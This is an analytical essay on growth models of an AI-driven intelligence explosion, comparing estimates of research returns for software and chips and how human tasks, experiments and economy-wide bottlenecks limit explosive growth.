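Let r_S be the returns to research effort in software and r_H the returns in chips. Suppose that AI does all the research on both, and that the number of chips stays constant while each chip gets better. One percent more AI researchers eventually improve software by r_S percent and chips by r_H percent. Both improvements add researchers, so the next round starts with r_S + r_H percent more of them. Growth explodes if

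r_S + r_H > 1

Suppose both values are 0.6. If only software improves, the successive gains from 1 percent more researchers are 0.6 percent, 0.36 percent and so on, which add up to 1.5 percent. The same is true if only chips improve. But if software and chips both improve, each round adds 1.2 times as many researchers as the round before.

With λ = 1 and an initial doubling time of one year, if only software improves, each doubling takes about 59 percent longer than the one before. If chips also improve, starting at the same pace, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the one before, and both technologies reach a singularity after about 4.3 years. Chips would probably start more slowly, because a better design is of no use until a factory has made it. A slower start would delay the explosion, but the condition for an explosion doesn't depend on how fast either technology improves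 at first.

More generally, an improvement in one technology may help the other more or less than it helps itself. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further p percent in software and q percent in chips, while a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further s percent in chips and t percent in software. If p and s are both below 1, neither technology explodes by itself. Together they explode if

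q × t > (1 − p)(1 − s)

The left side is the strength of the loop that runs from software to chips and back. The right side measures how far each technology falls short of exploding alone, so two technologies that are both close to that threshold need only a weak loop to explode together. For example, if p and s are both 0.9, the right side is only 0.01, and q and t need to be just above 0.1.

This is why a small amount of automation outside software can have a large effect in such models. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in chip research and people do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the condition becomes r_S + f × r_H > 1. The chip data imply an r_H of roughly 5 when λ is 1. With that value and an r_S of 0.9, f only has to exceed 2 percent. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research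 and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Their model also includes the loop through output, in which a richer economy can pay for more research.

In Li's analysis, describing technology in more detail makes fully endogenous growth a more special case. But it makes an explosion less of one, because each further technology that raises research input adds to the loop and makes the threshold easier to pass. Steady growth on a fixed number of chips still needs only one exact condition, here r_S + r_H = 1.

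However, the sum exaggerates the feedback if it counts one technology as two. And if past software progress depended partly on better chips, attributing all of it to software research makes r_S too high.

### When people were accumulable

For most of history, people were also an input that could accumulate. Kremer described a feedback loop in which better technology supported more people, who produced more ideas.

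We can write this as a version of the same loop. Suppose that land is fixed and that it accounts for a share z of food production. Food per person is then proportional to A/P^z, where P is the population. If the population always grows until food per person is back at subsistence, A must be proportional to P^z. Putting this into the ideas production function, with everyone counting as a potential inventor, gives the growth rate of the population:

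g_P ∝ P^(λ − z(1−φ))

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, that is, if r is greater than z. This is another form of the condition for an automated economy, because 1 − α in that condition is the share of production that depends on a fixed input. The fixed input is land in the ancient economy and human labour in the automated one.

Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, which implies an exponent close to 1. Each doubling of the population took about half as long as the one before. If λ was 1 and land mattered for food, φ must also have been close to 1, far above the modern estimate of about −2. If r had been 0.32, as it is for today's economy as a whole, and land had accounted for a third of production, growth would not have accelerated.

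So the historical pattern fits Jones's equation with people as the input that accumulates, but not if the equation uses the parameters that Bloom and colleagues measured. Returns to research may have been higher in the distant past, or something else, such as better institutions, may have contributed to the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu think this second explanation deserves some weight. They also acknowledge reasonable debate about how reliable the ancient data are.

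The loop ended during the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Better technology then raised income per person instead of the number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that semi-endogenous theory accounts for both periods, since it predicts that growth accelerates while technology limits the population and stops accelerating once population growth slows. They also note that the highest rates of long-run economic growth, about 3 percent a year, are similar to the highest rates of population growth, as the theory predicts.

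They count this record as moderately strong evidence that growth would accelerate again if AI workers could substitute for people and be multiplied. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (at least 30 percent a year) this century at only about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate, partly because it applies growth models far outside the range of the data that support them.

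## Whether measured returns to research are high enough

If AI systems did all the research on AI software and the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would speed up with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1. Nobody can measure r under those conditions yet. The available estimates rely on records of human research, and those for software range from below 1 to above 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

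Jones's formula for long-run growth, λn/(1 − φ), is r times the growth rate of research input, n. On a balanced growth path, therefore,

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research input

This method doesn't require separate values for λ and φ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to the American data of Bloom and colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r was about 1.41/5.15 = 0.27. Over the whole period, research input doubled almost five times, while productivity doubled a little more than once.

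Bloom and colleagues' own figure of 0.32 comes from a slightly different calculation. For chips, dividing 35 percent growth in transistor density by about 7 percent growth in research input gives the r of about 5 used earlier.

The ratio equals r only if technology is growing at a steady rate. If research input is growing too slowly to sustain the current pace of progress, that pace will fall, and in the meantime the ratio is higher than r. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is lower than r.

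### Estimates for software

Computer chess shows how inaccurate the ratio can be. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing it needed to play equally well, and its research input by the number of tests run each day on the platform where developers try out changes. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, which would be more than enough for an explosion.

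Erdil and colleagues then fitted the whole ideas production function to 255 data points. They allowed for random jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They estimated r at 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio.

Their fitted values, λ = 0.39 and φ = 0.52, explain the difference. With these values, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so growth of 55 percent could not last. But it would slow gradually, because even close to the balanced path, half of the remaining gap takes almost eight years to close. A decade of data is therefore too short for the simple ratio to measure returns reliably.

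The standard error of the chess estimate is 0.15, so an r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. If the chess values applied exactly to AI research, progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling of software efficiency on fixed chips taking about 6 percent longer than the one before.

In four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for how fast efficiency had improved. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent probability of r being between 0.03 and 37.5, and used that figure to narrow the range.

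| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Logic-puzzle ("SAT") solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and its data are especially rough. The two-year doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

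Research input in these fields is the number of people who published papers on the subject. For computer vision, this count includes many people who were not trying to make the best systems more efficient. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Faster growth in research input would mean a lower r. The ranges in the table don't include this uncertainty, since they depend on both the equation and the measure of research input being correct.

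### Adjusting the estimates for AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from these results and gives the most weight to computer vision. It also roughly estimates r for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That gives an r of 4, although the report warns that its assumptions are questionable.

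Past studies of efficiency omit several ways in which software improves. For example, developers made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations. This was a large improvement, but a measure of the computing needed to reach a given test score would largely miss it. Eth and Davidson think that counting such new capabilities might double their estimate of r, and that including better prompting, fine-tuning and other methods that add to gains in training efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

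They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. Past researchers gained computing power for experiments every year, so some of the progress credited to them in the estimates may have come from the added computing power.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they rest mostly on judgement, and each can be as large as the gap between a slowdown and an explosion. The vision data also measure the computing needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the computing needed to run a trained system. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at similar rates in language models, but they note that the vision estimate can't directly show whether an explosion would occur.

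A companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), reports an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

The note makes similar adjustments for chip technology. It starts with an r of about 5, from earlier work by Davidson, and lowers it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. Better chips can also run more capable AI systems, which might raise r to 6. The note then lowers r to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and reduces it further to account for experts who think current chip technology is approaching its limits. It gives a 65 percent chance that better chip designs alone could sustain acceleration,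 and 75 percent for software and chip designs together.

### A newer estimate for language models

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r using data on the companies that build the most advanced language models. They assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. Research staff at these companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research input has also tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

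(Logarithms are necessary because these growth rates are so high. Efficiency that triples every year grows at a continuous rate of ln 3, or 110 percent.)

The value of 1 is less exact than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and the table shows the r each would imply.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research input triples each year | r if research input doubles each year |
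|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Initial training, the estimate used above | 3-fold | 1 | 1.6 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages of training, a later estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The growth of research input is just as important and no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers, weighting each by its share of research spending. A company that spends its money well would buy more of whichever input adds most per dollar, so under standard assumptions an input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it.

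Suppose a third of research spending goes on salaries and the rest on experiments, and that each year staff doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold. Total research input then grows about 2.8-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.07, but counting only staff as input would give 1.58.

So leaving out experiments can make r look much too high. The omission is serious for AI companies because, by one estimate, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent. An overestimate of r would be especially misleading about an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, because only the number of AI researchers could grow.

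The difference between small and large models in the table raises another doubt. If the best new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, past progress depended partly on companies building ever larger models, and progress would slow once computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have found these algorithms because their companies were scaling up and had little use for others. If so, they might find different ones if chips became scarce.

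### Why human data may mislead about AI

A more basic problem with the American data is that productivity and research input rose closely together, with a correlation of 0.97. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and φ as three independent observations would. They could not rule out that λ is zero and that something other than research raised productivity.

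If λ is positive, their fitted estimate of r is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06. This is quite close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate, so we can estimate r fairly precisely from the data if we already believe that research drives productivity. There are good reasons to believe this, but the correlation adds little to them. The chess data provide better evidence for it, because the number of tests rose and fell in ways that the program's efficiency did not, and λ is significantly above zero.

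For AI, the separate values matter even when r is known. Doubling times can lengthen quickly or slowly with the same r, as the earlier examples showed. A low λ would also reduce the benefit of running very many copies at the start.

Estimates of r from human research are also uncertain when applied to AI, and they may be too low. Kirk-Giannini noted that later hires may be weaker than earlier ones. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the usual method of dividing research spending by wages may not fully correct for this. If average quality fell, effective research input grew more slowly than measured, so the true r is higher than estimated.

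If the quality of the average American researcher fell by 1 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, effective research input grew by 4.15 percent a year instead of 5.15 percent, and r rises from 0.27 to 0.34. For r to reach 1, quality would have had to fall by 3.7 percent a year, leaving the average researcher in 2014 less than a tenth as productive as in 1948. Falling quality could therefore matter a good deal for software, where estimates of r are already near 1, but not plausibly for the economy as a whole.

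Copies of an AI system don't become less talented as their number grows. Using r from human research without correcting for researcher quality therefore understates the returns to adding AI researchers, unless the copies lose as much by duplicating each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that people, AI systems and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, with the same diminishing returns whatever the mix of the three.

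### How strong the feedback is today

People still do much of AI research, so r alone doesn't determine whether progress feeds on itself today. Better software improves AI systems, but the improved systems may raise total research effort only a little. The strength of the present loop is

r × e

where e is the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. In the earlier model of full automation on fixed chips, e is 1. While people and experiments supply part of the effort, e is usually lower.

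Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. This requires r × e above 1.

The estimate of e uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Judging from past models, doubling training efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

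The observed figure covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a coding tool. Studies at that time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Since then, Anthropic's models have gained 16 points, and its engineers have reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. This makes e about 0.56, so with r equal to 1 the feedback would be a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

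Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. A given percentage gain in productivity on engineering tasks also raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, since research needs experiments as well as labour. This supports the conclusion that feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

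But the conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, as it would be if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent, and the observed 9 percent is enough. The observed figure is enough for any r above about 1.8, and the upper end of Eth and Davidson's range is higher than that even if chips are held fixed.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year of progress. In the extreme case where the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the later points would have added about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, citing OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

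Such rapid change also makes r harder to measure, because research input may now be growing much faster than before. If input jumps one year and progress has not yet caught up, r would look lower than it is.

In a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They are least sure how much improvements in AI systems speed up algorithmic progress. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

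#### What full automation would change

The calculation for today's loop doesn't cover the case where AI systems do all the research, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate the effect per point, which we can extend to that case. An earlier study implies that raising an AI system's score on the index by one point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old system. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems.

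With r again equal to 1, the 30 percent figure makes the loop self-sustaining once running AI systems takes up more than about half of research spending. With the 15 percent figure, the loop falls just short even if it takes up all of that spending. These results are only illustrative, because the 15 to 30 percent range combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and no company publishes its spending share. They do show that automation alone could make a loop that is too weak today self-sustaining, without any change in r.

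A loop that becomes self-sustaining might not stay that way, because automation may help some parts of AI research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that can improve only one of the two algorithms needed to train its successor. If each algorithm uses half the computation, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI systems learned to improve the other algorithm too.

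They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI systems find better algorithms from the broad capabilities that most other work requires. The loop requires only the narrow kind. Algorithms are relatively easy to test, so AI systems might become extremely good at improving them while progressing much more slowly at work where success is hard to check. Efficiency could then explode without a comparable explosion in general intelligence or economic output.

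### Rapid progress with r below 1

Eth and Davidson consider the case where r is 0.7 once AI has fully automated its own research, with the number of chips fixed. They suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together take a little under a year and make software about 30 times more efficient.

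Over the full year, the same assumptions give a 46-fold improvement. An improvement of that size would take about three and a half years at Cunningham and colleagues' historical rate of threefold a year. The second year of automated research brings only a further fourfold improvement.

Most of this progress comes from the assumed initial speed. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and they guess automation might cut this to a month or two. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the same chips can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that number is rising. But the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much thinking as a few thousand people.

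The table shows how many times better software is after one year of full automation, depending on r and on how long the first doubling takes. It assumes that λ is 1 and the number of chips stays fixed.

| First doubling takes | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2 months | 5 | 14 | 64 | about 590 |
| 1 month | 8 | 46 | about 4,100 | infinite after 9 months |

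If automation brings no initial speed-up, all four values of r give much the same progress in the first year, and whether r is above or below 1 matters only later. If the first doubling takes a month, values of 0.7 and 1.2 give vastly different results, although both are well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Even an r of 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, would then bring almost two years' worth of progress in the first year.

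The high values in the last column also require r to stay above 1 while software improves many times over. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero at whatever physical limit exists for software on a given set of chips. They see no good reason for that limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People are the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and are probably not close to the most intelligent beings possible. This makes a low limit less likely, but r could still fall quickly on the way to a high one.

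## What happens when some research inputs stay scarce

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI systems do all the research and that their labour is the only input. But people may still do some of the research, and experiments need chips as well as labour. Whether growth can still explode depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plentiful AI labour can make up for an input that stays scarce.

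### Partial automation with an elasticity of 1

Suppose that AI systems do a share f of the tasks in software research and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 1, 1 percent more AI labour raises total research effort by f percent. On a fixed number of chips, AI labour is proportional to the efficiency of software, A, so research effort is proportional to A^f. The ideas production function then becomes

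dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + fλ)

Growth speeds up if φ + fλ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as

f × r > 1

If r is 1.2, software progress can explode on its own only if AI does more than 83 percent of the research tasks. If r is 2, AI has to do more than half. If r is 1 or less, software progress can't explode on its own, however much of the research AI does.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a condition for four sectors, which we can build up in the same way. Take software research, chip research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods, and call AI's share of the tasks in each f_S, f_H, f_G and f_Y. Then follow a 1 percent increase in AI labour through the economy:

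- Software research effort rises by f_S percent, so software eventually improves by f_S × r_S percent.
- Chips improve by f_H × r_H percent for the same reason.
- General technology improves by f_G × r_G percent. With the extra machines that this pays for, output rises by f_G × r_G/(1 − α) percent, where α is the share of production that machines already do.
- AI also does some of the work that people used to do in production, which raises output by a further f_Y percent once the stock of machines has caught up.

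Better software and better chips add to AI labour directly, and higher output pays for more chips. If the four gains together exceed the original 1 percent, each round is larger than the last. The condition for an explosion is therefore

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_G r_G/(1 − α) + f_Y > 1

The first two terms are a technological loop, and the last two are an economic loop.

For rough values, take an r of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy as a whole, and set α to 0.4. The third term is then 0.53 × f_G. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector it enters, that share has to exceed the following thresholds:

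| Where AI does research or production tasks | Sum if AI does all of them | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All four sectors | 7.5 | 13% |

These match the thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' calibration. Chip research accounts for most of the effect, since its r is by far the highest. If r for chips were 3, as it might be after adjusting for the equipment that chip research needs, the last threshold would rise from 13 to 18 percent.

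The simulation that reaches a singularity in six years assumes that AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. If AI instead does 15 percent of the tasks in every sector, the singularity takes about 16 years, and at 20 percent it takes about nine. The simulation takes these shares as given, so the years count from when AI reaches them. It also assumes high investment rates, and an economy that put less of its output into machines and research would take longer.

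The sum above determines whether growth explodes, but not when. It is 1.33 in the six-year scenario and 1.5 in the nine-year scenario, so the stronger loop is slower. Software already improves much faster than most technology, so a loop that runs mainly through software starts out faster.

The six-year result also depends on r for software. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the other three terms add up to about 0.33, so software has to supply the remaining 0.67. Estimates of r for software fall both above and below 0.67.

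### When AI labour is a poor substitute

A threshold of 13 percent is low because an elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption. It means an economy can make up for any shortage of people by using enough AI labour on the tasks that AI can do. The test kitchen can't do this if each new recipe needs one hour of writing and one hour of tasting. An AI system that writes a million recipes a day saves the cooks half their time, which they can spend on tasting. The kitchen then doubles its output of tested recipes, but even faster writing would not raise output further.

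The kitchen has an elasticity of zero, because no amount of writing replaces any tasting. The same kind of limit exists at every elasticity below 1. Let ε be the elasticity, h the share of tasks that people still do, and P the number of human researchers, who move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others. Even with infinite AI labour, research effort can't exceed

P × (1/h)^(1/(1 − ε))

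The table shows how far research effort can rise above what the same people would achieve without AI:

| Share of tasks that AI does | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |

The thresholds of 13, 17 and 20 percent therefore disappear. If φ is below 1, the number of people is constant and humans do a fixed share of tasks, however small, growth eventually slows. AI then has only a level effect, like a research subsidy in Jones's model. That effect can still be large. If r is 1, a 100-fold increase in research effort would eventually make technology 100 times better.

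If φ were above 1, technology would reach a singularity even with only human researchers, but output still might not explode. If technology made only machines more productive, and people still did some of the tasks in producing goods, the amount of human labour would cap the output of goods, just as it caps research effort in the table.

### How fast the remaining tasks must go

These limits assume that the human share stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. We can work out how fast that must be for software research on a fixed number of chips.

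Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in software lets AI take over m percent of the tasks that people still do, so h is proportional to A^(−m). Substituting this into the limit above shows that research effort rises in proportion to A^(m/(1 − ε)). Putting that into the ideas production function gives a growth rate of

g ∝ A^(λm/(1 − ε) − (1 − φ))

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires

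m > (1 − ε)/r

For example, let r be 1.2 and ε be 0.5, and suppose people start with 10 percent of the tasks. An explosion then requires m to be above 0.42, which means every doubling of software efficiency must remove at least a quarter of the remaining human tasks. After ten doublings, people would have less than 0.6 percent of the tasks left. If each doubling removed only 15 percent of the remaining human tasks, people would still have 2 percent after ten doublings, and growth would be slowing. Whether growth explodes or slows can therefore depend on a very small share of the work.

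Beyond a certain speed, faster automation also stops helping. In the example, once each doubling removes more than 29 percent of the remaining tasks, AI labour replaces people as the scarce input, and the condition goes back to r > 1. If r is below 1, no pace of automation makes software explode on fixed chips.

Automation at a steady annual pace is not enough for an explosion either; it has to speed up as technology improves. If the human share falls by x percent every year regardless of technology, the limit on research effort rises by x/(1 − ε) percent a year. This has the same effect as growth in the number of researchers, so technology's growth rate settles at r times that rate, as in Jones's formula. With x at 10 percent and the other values as before, software would improve by 24 percent a year indefinitely.

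### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

An AI system able to do everything a human researcher does would remove the human bottleneck but still need chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well research labour can replace computing power. In their model, research effort combines the two, and AI labour grows with the quality of algorithms while computing power stays fixed. The condition for algorithms to improve explosively depends on the elasticity:

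| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| below 1 | φ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight of compute in research effort. For φ below 1, the middle condition is again f × r > 1, but f is now labour's weight instead of the automated share. If labour and experiments had equal weight, r would have to be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, algorithmic progress explodes only if it would have done so with a constant number of human researchers, a condition that Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

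One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers comes from how AI companies responded to prices. The elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per researcher for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies should buy much more of it per researcher if the two inputs replace each other easily. If they don't, the ratio should change little, and wages should take up a growing share of the research budget.

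Whitfill and Wu use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 if they also allow for errors in the underlying data. At that elasticity, a company uses about 28 percent more compute per researcher when wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, and AI labour could largely replace experiments.

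However, an experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about how to train a much larger one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimate a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a company can run on models near the size of its largest. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of computation has become cheaper. Companies have still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they can't do without these experiments. In this version the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can substitute for the other.

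Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two versions of the estimate. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data behind it. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of a company's training runs shouldn't affect the estimate, and doing so changes it completely.

The data are weak in both cases. No long record exists of how much compute these companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. They also pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

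The pattern reportedly survives several checks, but the first estimate is less stable than this suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, less than one standard error above the threshold of 1. With a different calculation of the price of compute, it is 0.89, below the threshold.

#### Close to an elasticity of 1

An elasticity of 1 is another knife edge. An explosion is possible above it, but below it a bottleneck is certain if φ is also less than 1. As with φ, being slightly below 1 may not matter for a long time. Suppose that labour and compute start with equal weight, compute stays fixed, and AI labour becomes infinite. At an elasticity of 0.89, research effort can still rise about 300-fold. At 0.5 it can only double, and at 0.3 it rises by about 35 percent. So an estimate of 0.89 is much closer in practice to 2.58 than to zero, and compute seriously limits rapid progress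 only if the elasticity is well below 1.

The estimates also describe companies whose ratio of compute to labour changed gradually as both grew. Full automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold with almost no new chips, and the elasticity might not stay the same over such a change.

#### Reasons to expect more from fixed compute

People who expect compute to be less of a constraint can argue that extra labour makes experiments more useful. Researchers with more time can design each experiment carefully, drop the unpromising ones, and test ideas on small models before extrapolating to large ones. Whitfill and Wu model this last possibility. If a researcher can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A one-off gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but a gain that keeps growing as AI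 systems improve could.

Better software may also reduce the computation that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the computation needed both to run an AI researcher and to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to research double, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and growth explodes if r is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

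Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this effect because the largest models use the more efficient algorithms too. Each full-size experiment then does more effective computation but uses as much physical compute as before. A company could avoid this by keeping its test models at the same level of ability and using the compute it saves to run more experiments. That would work as long as the results applied to the models it wanted to build.

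AI researchers and experiments also needn't become more efficient at the same rate. Suppose a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI researchers brings only a half percent gain in the efficiency of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them is low, experiments become the scarce input, and growth explodes only if r is above 2. In general, an explosion requires the effective supply of the scarcest input to rise by more than 1/r percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. The condition for automating the remaining human tasks has the same form.

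### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study bottlenecks across the whole economy. They model production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits output, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

At that elasticity, perfecting one part of the economy does little for the rest. Suppose that AI performs tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and becomes infinitely productive at them. If nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

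(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 20 percent. The gain would be 50 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and 238 percent if it were 0.75.

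These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already doing them, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 48 percent instead of under 20, which is still far from an explosion.

#### What past automation suggests

The evidence for a low elasticity comes partly from how income has been divided between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If tasks were equally important and the elasticity were 1, the share of income going to machine owners would have risen by the same amount, but it rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Jones and Tonetti also cite Young (2025), who estimated an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour.

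Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the related example of computers. They are now everywhere, yet information technology still accounts for less than 5 percent of the economy's value added because its prices have fallen so fast. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted a growing share of their spending to them.

Jones and Tonetti then use the history of automation to measure how fast machines improve. They find that in private business, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost, even with all the improvements to machines.

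The weakest part of this work is the count of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in different years. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Both figures are lower bounds, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on those answers.

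#### Why the explosion takes so long

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which research produces better machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research. They use pessimistic returns to knowledge, with λ at 1 and φ at −2, so r is one third. In the central case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Whether growth explodes then depends on

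Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s_K/(1 − s_K))

θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines, respectively, become more productive at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The last factor depends on s_K, the long-run share of income that goes to capital, and accounts for the additional machines that higher output makes possible. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

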